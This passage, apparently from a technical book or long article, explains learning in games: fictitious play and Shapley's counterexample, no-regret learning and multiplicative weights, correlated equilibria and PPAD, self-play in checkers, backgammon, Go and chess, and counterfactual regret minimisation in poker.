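Robinson's theorem does not extend to games in which the players' interests only partly conflict. In 1964 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley gave a counterexample in which each player has three actions. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

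| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 1/3. Suppose they begin at row 1, column 1. The column player earns nothing there and eventually switches to column 3. The row player then earns nothing and eventually switches to row 3, after which the column player moves to column 2. Play passes through six cells and returns to its starting point.

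A player switches only once the opponent's new action has appeared often enough to outweigh the record of the old ones, so the wait grows as the record does. In the long run, each stay in a cell lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, and each complete cycle takes almost ten times as long as the previous one. The latest stays therefore always make up a large share of the history, and the frequencies move around a loop that never comes near the equilibrium. Shapley showed that this failure does not depend on the exact payoffs or the tie-breaking rule. He thought it could occur only in games with elements of both coordination and competition.

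### Regret

Fictitious play has a different weakness even in zero-sum games, which is that an opponent can predict it. The lecture notes *Approximating the Solution* use this game as an exercise:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | √2 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 |

The game's value is $2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.59. If the row player uses fictitious play, the column player can predict each move and choose the other column, so the row player earns 0 in every round. Over time the column player chooses column 1 about 41% of the time, so the row player would have earned about 0.59 per round by always choosing row 1.

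Regret measures this kind of failure. Let $g_t(i)$ be what action $i$ would earn in round $t$ against the opponent's strategy, and let $x_t$ be the learner's own mixed strategy in that round. After $T$ rounds the regret is

$$R_T = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^T g_t(i) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^T \sum_i x_t(i)\, g_t(i),$$

the payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus what the learner gained. The fictitious player above has a regret of about 0.59 per round. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret $R_T/T$ tends to zero against every opponent, including one who knows the learning rule.

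David Blackwell and James Hannan showed in 1956 and 1957 that such learners exist. Hannan's method is close to fictitious play, except that the learner adds random noise to the scores before choosing the highest. When two actions have similar scores the opponent can no longer tell which will come next, and when one is far ahead the noise makes no difference. Blackwell's result came from a theory of games whose payoffs are vectors. The learner keeps a separate regret for each action and steers the whole list towards values at or below zero. (Poker programs later used a related rule, regret matching.)

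### Multiplicative weights

Another no-regret method gives each action a weight and multiplies the weight after every round by a factor that depends on how well the action did. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, generalised it from an algorithm by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth for combining predictions. In terms of payoffs, the update is

$$x_{t+1}(i) = \frac{x_t(i)\, e^{\eta g_t(i)}}{\sum_k x_t(k)\, e^{\eta g_t(k)}},$$

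where the positive number $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose a learner starts with probability 1/3 on each of rock, paper and scissors, and the opponent plays rock. The payoffs are 0, 1 and −1. With $\eta = 0.5$ the new probabilities are 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19. Fictitious play would move straight to paper, and multiplicative weights approaches the same behaviour as $\eta$ grows.

The same update is the solution of an optimisation problem. Suppose the learner chooses the next strategy to earn as much as possible against the opponent's latest one, but pays a KL penalty for leaving its current strategy:

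$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \Big\{ \sum_i x(i)\, g_t(i) - \frac1\eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x \,\|\, x_t) \Big\}.$$

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another makes no difference, so $g_t(i) - \frac1\eta \log\frac{x(i)}{x_t(i)}$ has the same value for every action. Solving for $x(i)$ gives $x_t(i)\,e^{\eta g_t(i)}$ times a constant, which is the multiplicative-weights formula. Methods that balance the latest payoffs against a penalty of this type are called mirror descent methods. A squared-distance penalty would give ordinary gradient ascent instead of multiplicative weights.

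The last step of RLHF solves the same problem, with the reward in place of $g_t$ and $\beta$ in place of $1/\eta$. RLHF usually holds the reference policy fixed, whereas mirror descent replaces the reference with the newest strategy after each step.

The regret bound comes from tracking the total weight. Start each of $n$ actions with weight 1 and multiply weight $i$ by $e^{\eta g_t(i)}$ in round $t$, without rescaling. At the end, the best action alone has weight $e^{\eta G}$, where $G$ is its total payoff, so the logarithm of the total weight is at least $\eta G$. Each round also multiplies the total by the average of $e^{\eta g_t(i)}$ under the learner's strategy. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, an inequality of Wassily Hoeffding limits that average to $e^{\eta u_t + \eta^2/2}$, where $u_t$ is the learner's expected payoff in the round. Combining the two bounds gives

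$$\eta G \;\le\; \log n + \eta \sum_{t=1}^T u_t + \tfrac12\eta^2 T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_T \;\le\; \frac{\log n}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

A small step size makes the learner slow to find good actions, while a large one makes it overreact to each round. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{2\log n / T}$, which makes the average regret at most $\sqrt{2 \log n / T}$ however the opponent plays.

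### From low regret to equilibrium

Now let two learners play a zero-sum game against each other. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the averages of their strategies over $T$ rounds, and let $\bar u$ be the row player's average payoff. Against the column player's whole sequence of strategies, row $i$ would have earned $(A\bar y)_i$ per round, because the payoff is linear in the opponent's strategy. The row player's average regret is therefore

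$$\max_i\,(A\bar y)_i - \bar u .$$

The column player pays what the row player receives, so the column player's average regret is

$$\bar u - \min_j\,(\bar x^\top A)_j .$$

Adding the two removes $\bar u$ and leaves

$$\max_i\,(A\bar y)_i - \min_j\,(\bar x^\top A)_j ,$$

which is exactly the duality gap of $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. If each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, the gap is at most $2\varepsilon$, and the average strategies are close to an equilibrium. The cancellation works only in zero-sum games, and it concerns the averages; the strategies the learners hold at the end can keep circling the equilibrium.

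With multiplicative weights on both sides, the gap after $T$ rounds is at most $2\sqrt{2\log n/T}$. For three actions and a target of 0.01, that requires

$$T = \frac{8 \log 3}{0.01^2} \approx 88{,}000$$

rounds, with a step size of 0.005. (Freund and Schapire's version of the bound is about twice as large and would call for some 352,000 rounds.) This is a worst-case figure. In rock–paper–scissors itself, two learners that start from equal probabilities are already at the equilibrium and never leave it, and fictitious play needed about 18,000 rounds. But the bound holds for every game with three actions and payoffs in this range, whereas the speed of fictitious play depends heavily on the game. It also grows slowly with the number of actions. A game with a million actions per player needs about 1.1 million rounds, although each round then involves updating a million weights for each player.

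The existence of such learners also proves von Neumann's theorem. For any pair of strategies, the duality gap is at least the difference between the two sides of the minimax equation. Since no-regret learners make the gap arbitrarily small, that difference must be zero. Freund and Schapire's proof uses only one learner, whose opponent sees the learner's strategy and plays a best response in every round. This opponent has no positive regret, so the learner's regret alone bounds the gap.

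Freund and Schapire applied this result to boosting, which combines many poor classifiers into a good one. In their game, one player picks a classifier, the other picks a training example, and the first player loses if the classifier mislabels the example. If some classifier does noticeably better than chance for every weighting of the examples, then by the minimax theorem some weighted vote of the classifiers labels every training example correctly. Multiplicative weights finds such a vote.

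### Learning in general games

Outside zero-sum games, no-regret learning still leads to a kind of equilibrium, though not necessarily a Nash equilibrium. When any number of no-regret learners play together, the distribution of their joint actions over all rounds so far approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player could do better on average by committing in advance to a single action while the others still follow the distribution.

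This condition can be weak. In the fictitious-play run of rock–paper–scissors above, both players choose the same move in every round, and the shares of rock–rock, paper–paper and scissors–scissors each approach one third. Both players earn 0, and any fixed action would also earn 0 on average, so this distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who knew the distribution and had drawn rock would know that the opponent had rock too, and would rather play paper.

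Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, from 1974, excludes such cases. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player only that player's own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying after hearing the recommendation. In the driving game, a public coin flip that sends both drivers left or both right is a correlated equilibrium, and it gives each driver a payoff of 1. In Shapley's game, the mediator can draw one of the six cells on the cycle with equal probability. A player told to choose row 1 then knows that the column is 1 or 3 with equal probability, so row 1 earns 1/2 on average and no other row earns more. The same reasoning applies to the other recommendations. Each player's expected payoff is 1/2, compared with 1/3 at the Nash equilibrium, because the mediator never draws the three cells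 where both players get 0.

To reach a correlated equilibrium, players need low swap regret. A player's swap regret is how much more the player could have earned by following a rule such as "whenever I chose rock, choose paper instead", with a separate replacement allowed for each action. One way to keep swap regret low is to run a separate no-regret learner for each action, responsible for the rounds in which the player chooses that action. The player then uses a mixed strategy that equals the average of the learners' recommended strategies, with each recommendation weighted by the probability that the mixed strategy gives to that learner's action.

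A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent, so a player's recommended action gives no information about what the others will do. This independence makes an equilibrium much harder to find. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities of the combinations of actions, so linear programming can find one. A Nash equilibrium also requires each of those probabilities to be the product of the players' separate probabilities, which makes the conditions nonlinear.

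### Why Nash equilibrium is hard to compute

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so computer scientists cannot show that finding one is hard by proving that it is hard to decide whether one exists, as they often do for other problems. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class of search problems for which a particular kind of argument guarantees that a solution exists.

The problem starts with a huge but finite collection of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. A short program can report the neighbours of any point, but the collection is far too large to list. One known point has an arrow out and none in, and the task is to find a dead end or another starting point. Following the arrows from the known point must lead to a dead end, because the collection is finite and the path can never revisit a point. The first point has no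 incoming arrow, and each later point has only the one the path arrived by. Following the path always works, but the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the program, and nobody knows a shortcut that works in general.

PPAD contains every problem that a computer can efficiently translate into this one. It includes finding approximate Brouwer fixed points, which connects it to Nash's proof. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that computing a Nash equilibrium to a given precision is PPAD-complete for four-player games, meaning that every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. Later that year Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved the same for two players. A fast method for finding Nash equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, but no one has proved that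 it doesn't. Many particular games are still easy to solve.

The result also limits what learning can achieve. If an efficient learning rule quickly led the players of every two-player game to a Nash equilibrium, simulating those players would be a fast way to compute one. The same limit applies to three-player zero-sum games, because adding a bystander, as in the driving game, turns any two-player game into one without making an equilibrium easier to find.

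## Self-play in board games, 1959–2018

Chess is what game theorists call a game of perfect information, because the players move in turn and both see the whole board. In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Perfect play therefore needs no randomness, which makes self-play easier in board games than in games like rock–paper–scissors, where each player has to hide the next move.

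A smaller game shows why. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With one or two stones left, the player to move wins at once. With three, every move leaves one or two, so the player to move loses. With four or five, the player to move can leave three and win. Continuing upwards, the player to move loses at every multiple of three and wins at every other number. The same reasoning works for any finite game of this kind. If $V(s)$ is the result of perfect play for the player to move in position $s$ (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), then

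$$V(s) = \max_a \big[-V(s_a)\big],$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, with the opponent to move.

If a single deterministic policy plays both sides, and changing any one of its moves would never improve the mover's result, then its results against itself satisfy the equation above. Since the equation fixes every value from the end of the game backwards, the policy must be perfect. A program that keeps correcting its moves can therefore settle only on perfect play, and its final policy is an equilibrium strategy without any averaging. In rock–paper–scissors, no deterministic policy is stable in this way.

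The difficulty is with "at any position", because self-play visits only the positions that the program's own moves lead to and may never correct mistakes in other positions.

### Samuel's checkers program

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel described a program that learned partly by playing against itself on an IBM computer. It normally looked at least three moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as how many more pieces one side had. It then worked backwards from these scores, assuming each side would choose the move with the best score for itself.

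In self-play, two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha adjusted its weights during a game, while Beta's stayed fixed. After each move, Alpha compared the score it had given the previous position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. When Alpha won, Beta copied its weights. After three losses, the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero so that Alpha would not stay stuck with poor weights.

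Learning from the difference between successive predictions is now known as temporal-difference learning, and Sutton (1988) calls Samuel's program its earliest and best-known use. Samuel noted that the program could eliminate this difference by giving every position the same score. To prevent this, he fixed the weight for piece advantage by hand.

In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its weights fluctuated erratically. One cause was that bad moves by Beta made Alpha's positions look better than they were. Samuel made the program learn less when a position turned out better than predicted, among other changes, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. He judged the result a better-than-average player, though it still could not win a basic endgame with two kings against one in a double corner. Years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of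 Checkers. II*, he reported much stronger play from newer methods, but the program still could not outplay the masters.

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon closed Samuel's loophole by training the last prediction of every game towards the actual result. In backgammon, two players race their pieces around a board according to dice rolls, and a player can send a lone enemy piece back to the start. The dice add chance, but both players see every roll and the whole board, so perfect play still needs no randomised moves.

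As Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains, a neural network takes a position and estimates the expected outcome. After each roll, the program scores the position that every legal move would lead to and picks the best one for the side moving. The same network plays both sides, starting from random weights. If $Y_t$ is its estimate at step $t$ and $w_t$ its weights, the update is

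$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t) \sum_{k=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-k}\, \nabla_w Y_k .$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the change in the weights that raises the estimate for position $k$ fastest. When the estimate rises from one step to the next, the update raises the estimates for earlier positions. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the latest position gets the full correction, the one before it half, and the one before that a quarter. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$.

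Early games between random networks could last thousands of moves, but within a few thousand games the network had learned to hit enemy pieces and protect its own. With only the raw board as input, it matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program trained on expert games. It did so after 200,000 games by Tesauro's count, or about 300,000 according to *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. For later versions Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, so the program that challenged the world's best players did not rely on self-play alone. From version 2.0 it also looked ahead to the opponent's reply. The chapter lists these results:

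| Version | Self-play games | Opponents | Points won or lost | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel and others | −13 in 51 games | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | Various grandmasters | −7 in 38 games | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Robertie | −1 in 40 games | −0.03 |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | Kazaros | +6 in 20 games | +0.30 |

These are small samples for a game with dice and stakes that can double. Experts also tested TD-Gammon's choices by playing out disputed positions thousands of times with different rolls. For 30 years they had played opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, and after that move had some success in tournaments, nearly all of them switched to it.

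Tesauro gave several reasons why backgammon suited the method. The dice force the program into varied positions, whereas in a game without chance it could settle into a narrow set of positions and learn a terrible strategy that looked consistent when it played itself. Researchers had seen such failures in checkers and Go. Because of the dice and the forward movement of the pieces, even random games end, so the network always gets a result to learn from. The chance of winning changes smoothly between similar positions, and simple rules such as "exposed pieces are bad" are enough to beat a human beginner. The network could play at master level even though its estimates were often off by a tenth of a point, because the moves it compared led to similar positions with similar errors, which largely cancelled out.

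### Markov games and minimax-Q

In many contests, such as football, players choose their moves at the same time, and a predictable striker is easy to block. Michael Littman's 1994 paper *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* adapted reinforcement learning to such contests. In each state $s$ of a two-player zero-sum Markov game, one player picks an action $a$ while the other picks an action $o$. The state and the two actions determine a reward $r$ and the probability of each next state $s'$. A matrix game is a Markov game with one state.

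Littman started from Q-learning, a standard method for a single learner. It keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves the entry some way towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Minimax-Q adds the opponent's action to the table and replaces the maximum with the value of a matrix game:

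$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

$$V(s) = \max_{x} \min_{o} \sum_a x(a)\, Q(s,a,o).$$

Here $x$ is a mixed strategy over the learner's actions. Each state has its own payoff matrix, whose entries include the estimated value of the play that follows, and the algorithm solves each matrix by linear programming. When the players take turns, the formula reduces to ordinary maxima and minima, as in Zermelo's theorem.

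If the learner tries every pair of actions in every state infinitely often, and the step size $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to the correct values. The resulting strategy guarantees the value of the game against any opponent. Littman had no proof of convergence in 1994, but in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* he recalls finding one later with Csaba Szepesvári. He also points out that the condition is hard to meet, because an opponent has no reason to lead the learner through every state. After limited training, the learner may therefore play very badly in states it has rarely seen.

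Littman tested the algorithm on a simple football game on a four-by-five grid. He trained one pair of minimax-Q learners against each other and one pair of ordinary Q-learners, for a million steps each. He then froze a policy from each pair and trained a separate challenger to beat each one. The table shows the percentage of completed games that each frozen policy won.

| Opponent | Q-learning | Minimax-Q |
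|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Hand-written program | 76.3 | 53.7 |
| Challenger trained to beat it | 0.0 | 37.5 |

The Q-learner appeared stronger than the minimax-Q policy, but it lost every game against an opponent trained to beat it, because Q-learning produces deterministic policies and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q policy would have broken even with its own challenger if it had converged, but it did not break even.

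### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Go has perfect information, but it has far too many positions to store in a table, and it has no dice to vary the games. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning partly from millions of human expert moves. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), started from random play and learned only from games against itself.

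The main idea of AlphaGo Zero was to use search to improve the policy during training. Tesauro and Gregory Galperin had already used search to improve backgammon play in 1996, in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*. Their program simulated games to the end after each candidate move and chose the move with the best average result, which cut the error rate by a factor of four to six. AlphaGo Zero also trained its network to reproduce the outcome of the search.

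One training cycle begins with the current network playing against itself. Given a position, the network returns a probability $p(a)$ for each move and an estimate $v$ of the final result, between −1 and 1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one starts at the current position and works down a tree of possible continuations, always choosing the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)},$$

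where $N(s,a)$ counts how often earlier simulations tried the move and $Q(s,a)$ is the average result they found. The second term favours moves that the network likes and the search has not tried much. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds that estimate to the averages on the way back, reversing the sign for each change of player.

The shares of the simulations that went to each move form a new policy $\pi$, usually stronger than the network's first guess. The program draws its move from $\pi$, plays on to the end, and records the winner as $z = 1$ or $-1$ from the point of view of the player to move. Every position then provides two targets, and training minimises

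$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a) \;+\; \kappa \lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term trains $v$ to predict the winner, and the second trains $p$ to match the search. The third keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 70% and 30%, but the search finds a reply that refutes the first move and changes the probabilities to 25% and 75%. The second term is then 0.99, and it falls to its minimum of 0.56 when the network's probabilities match those from the search.

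The updated network becomes the next opponent. In AlphaGo Zero, it first had to win at least 55% of 400 games against the best network so far, much as Alpha had to beat Beta. AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), dropped this test and always used the latest network for self-play.

After three days and about five million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The AlphaZero preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), reports superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours of starting from random play. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the self-play games. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 8 losses and 2 draws,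 and AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero outperformed AlphaGo Zero without exploiting the symmetries of the Go board.

### Strong play and exploitability

In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. By Zermelo's theorem, a perfect player would never lose if perfect play leads to a draw, would win every game as White if White can force a win, and would win every game as Black if Black can force a win. AlphaZero's record fits none of these cases, so it does not play perfectly.

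Matches against existing programs cannot show how far an opponent could exploit a self-play program's mistakes. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy when a table stores every position separately. With a neural network, correcting the output for one position can make it worse for another, and the network's errors also affect the search that relies on it. In Go, researchers later exploited such weaknesses by training opponents that beat superhuman programs. To reduce them in the video game StarCraft II, DeepMind trained its AlphaStar program against a population of opponents.

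### Tree search and language models

Language models seem an obvious next use for this kind of search. When a model earns a reward for a correct answer, ordinary reinforcement learning must determine which of perhaps 100,000 tokens contributed to it. In the podcast episode *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch*, Dwarkesh Patel contrasts this with AlphaGo, whose search he says suggests a strictly better action at every move. That is an overstatement, since a search guided by a poor network can select a worse move, but a target for every move is far more informative than one reward at the end.

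Search over text has worked less well. A Go player has at most 362 choices, counting a pass, so 1,600 simulations can try the promising ones many times. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, and many different sentences can express the same step of an argument, so simulations rarely return to the same text. The search also needs a reliable estimate of how well a half-finished answer will turn out. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried tree search while developing its reasoning model R1 and reported in 2025 that it ran into both problems. Limiting the number of continuations at each point left the search stuck with mediocre answers, and the company could not train a value estimate good enough for the model to keep improving through its own search.

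## Regret minimisation and poker, 2000–2019

AlphaZero's search works because every position in chess or Go has a single value, which the program can estimate and pass back up the tree. In poker, the players hold private cards, so a position has no fixed value. How much a bet earns depends on what the opponent infers from it, and that inference depends on how often the player would make the same bet with other cards.

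*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates this with a version of rock–paper–scissors in which the first player chooses in secret before the second responds. If a program looks one move ahead and assumes that the second player will use the equilibrium mixture, all three choices have a value of 0, so the program might as well choose rock every time. An opponent who notices can then switch to paper, which lowers the value of rock to −1. Similarly, if a poker player bets only with the best possible hand, the opponents can fold every time, even though betting with that hand looks obviously right.

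### Bluffing in Kuhn poker

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a poker game small enough to solve by hand. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player passes or bets another chip. After a bet, the second player either folds, giving up the pot, or calls by matching the bet. After a pass, the second player can also pass or can bet, and if the second player bets, the first player has to fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains 2 chips if there was a bet and a call, and 1 chip otherwise.

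Suppose the first player opens by betting with probability $k$ when holding the king and $b$ when holding the jack, and never bets with the queen. A second player who holds the queen loses 1 by folding to a bet. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, which averages $2(b-k)/(b+k)$. This equals −1, the same as folding, when $b = k/3$. The second player should fold every queen if the first player bluffs less often than that, and call with every queen if the first player bluffs more often.

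The second player also has to call at a fixed rate. With the jack, the first player loses 1 by passing. A bluff loses 2 against the king, because the second player always calls with it. With the queen, the second player calls with probability $c$, so a bluff earns $1-3c$ on average. The king and the queen are equally likely, so bluffing and passing are equally good when $\tfrac12(-2) + \tfrac12(1-3c) = -1$, or $c = 1/3$.

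In one equilibrium the first player always opens with a pass. The second player then bets with every king and a third of the jacks, and the first player calls with every king and a third of the queens. (If the first player did open with a bet, the second would call with every king and a third of the queens.) The first player's average results are:

| First player's card | Against jack | Against queen | Against king |
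|---|---|---|---|
| **Jack** | – | −1 | −1 |
| **Queen** | 2/3 | – | −4/3 |
| **King** | 4/3 | 1 | – |

Averaged over the six equally likely deals, the value of the game to the first player is −1/18 of a chip per hand. In other equilibria, the first player sometimes opens with a bet, doing so with the jack up to a third of the time and with the king three times as often as with the jack.

In Kuhn poker, a player with the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king, and so must choose each action with the same probability in both cases. An information set is a group of states that the player to move cannot tell apart. Kuhn poker has 12 of them, six per player, because each player can hold any of three cards and can face two betting situations with each.

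### Regret matching

Larger poker games need thousands or billions of such frequencies, and programs find them by self-play with low regret. The usual learning rule is regret matching, which *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) introduced for games with any number of players. Each player switches from their current action to another with probability proportional to their regret for not having played that other action. The frequencies of the players' joint actions then converge to the set of correlated equilibria.

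Poker programs use a simpler version with one running total per action. If $g_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$ and $u_t$ is what the player did earn, the total after $t$ rounds is $R_t(a) = \sum_{s \le t} (g_s(a) - u_s)$. The next strategy is

$$x_{t+1}(a) = \frac{R_t^+(a)}{\sum_b R_t^+(b)}, \qquad R_t^+(a) = \max(R_t(a), 0),$$

or the uniform mixture if no total is positive. Suppose a player's rock loses to paper in the first round. Rock earned −1, paper would have earned 0 and scissors 1, so the regrets are 0, 1 and 2. The next mixture is therefore (0, 1/3, 2/3), whereas fictitious play would have moved entirely to scissors.

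A short calculation shows why regret stays low. Let $r_t(a) = g_t(a) - u_t$ be the regret from the latest round, with $u_t$ the player's expected payoff. The average of $r_t(a)$ under the player's own strategy is zero. Since that strategy is proportional to the positive totals, $\sum_a R_{t-1}^+(a)\, r_t(a)$ is zero as well. The cross terms therefore cancel when we square the new totals, which leaves

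$$\sum_a R_t^+(a)^2 \;\le\; \sum_a R_{t-1}^+(a)^2 + \sum_a r_t(a)^2 .$$

If payoffs span a range of $\Delta$ and there are $n$ actions, the last sum is at most $n\Delta^2$. After $T$ rounds no action's total regret can exceed $\Delta\sqrt{nT}$, so the average regret is at most $\Delta\sqrt{n/T}$. The bound for multiplicative weights grows with $\sqrt{\log n}$ instead of $\sqrt n$, so it is better when there are many actions. But a poker player usually has only a few actions, and regret matching has no step size to tune.

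### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A player could apply regret matching to complete plans for the whole game. Kuhn poker has $2^6 = 64$ such plans per player, but Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has more than $10^{86}$. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which instead runs a separate copy of regret matching at every information set.

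Each copy needs a payoff to learn from. For player $i$ at information set $I$, when the players use the strategies $\sigma$, CFR uses the counterfactual value

$$v_i(\sigma, I) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}^{\sigma}(h) \sum_{z} \pi^{\sigma}(h,z)\, u_i(z).$$

Here $h$ runs over the states in $I$ and $z$ over the possible ends of the game. The number $\pi^{\sigma}(h,z)$ is the probability of getting from $h$ to $z$, and $u_i(z)$ is the payoff there. The weight $\pi_{-i}^{\sigma}(h)$ is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to $h$, assuming that player $i$ does everything possible to get there. Leaving out the player's own probabilities means that the player can keep learning about situations that the current strategy avoids. The average regret for action $a$ is then

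$$R_i^T(I,a) = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T \big[ v_i(\sigma^t_{I \to a}, I) - v_i(\sigma^t, I) \big],$$

where $\sigma^t_{I\to a}$ is the same as $\sigma^t$ except that player $i$ always chooses $a$ at $I$.

If both players in Kuhn poker begin by choosing every action half the time, an opening bet with the jack is worth −0.5 to the first player, since half the time the opponent folds and half the time the bluff loses 2. Passing is worth −1.25, and the current mixture of the two is worth −0.875. The regret for each action is its value minus the mixture's, multiplied by the 1/3 chance of being dealt the jack, which gives 0.375/3 = 0.125 for betting and −0.125 for passing. Only betting has positive regret, so in the next round the first player always bluffs with the jack. By then the second player has switched to calling with every queen and king, so the bluff loses 2, while passing and folding would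 lose only 1. This adds 1/3 to the regret for passing, making it 0.208, and leaves the regret for betting at 0.125. In the third round the first player bluffs with probability 0.125/(0.125 + 0.208) = 37.5%, slightly above the range of 0 to 1/3 found in the equilibria.

Low regret at each information set is enough for low regret in the whole game, because, as Zinkevich and colleagues proved,

$$R_i^T \;\le\; \sum_{I} \max\Big(0,\; \max_a R_i^T(I,a)\Big).$$

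The argument works backwards from the end of the game. At a player's last decision, a different plan could have gained at most the regret for the best action there. At an earlier decision, a different plan can change both the action there and the player's later actions. Changing the action there gains at most the regret at that information set, and changing the later actions gains at most the sum of the regrets at the information sets that follow.

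This reasoning requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they did or saw. Without it, the regret of CFR is unknown in general, according to *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012).

Combining this inequality with the bound for regret matching gives an average regret of at most

$$R_i^T \le \frac{\Delta\, |\mathcal I_i| \sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt T},$$

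where $|\mathcal I_i|$ is the number of player $i$'s information sets and $|A_i|$ the largest number of actions at any of them. Since low regret for both players brings their average strategies close to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, the distance from equilibrium also shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. In Kuhn poker the bound is $4 \cdot 6 \cdot \sqrt2/\sqrt T$, so guaranteeing an average regret of 0.01 would take about 11.5 million rounds.

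The average strategy has to account for how often the player reaches each information set:

$$\bar\sigma_i^T(I)(a) = \frac{\sum_t \pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)\,\sigma_i^t(I)(a)}{\sum_t \pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)} .$$

The weight $\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)$ is the probability that the player's own choices in round $t$ are the ones needed to reach $I$. If the player's strategy in some round never leads to $I$, its probabilities at $I$ have zero weight.

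### Abstraction and its hidden cost

The first large test of CFR was heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear during the hand, which has four rounds of betting. The game has about $10^{18}$ states, too many to solve directly in 2007, so Zinkevich and colleagues used an abstraction, a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical. At each betting round they sorted hands into ten groups by strength, which reduced the number of states to $1.65 \times 10^{12}$. To save time, they sampled a single deal in each iteration of CFR.

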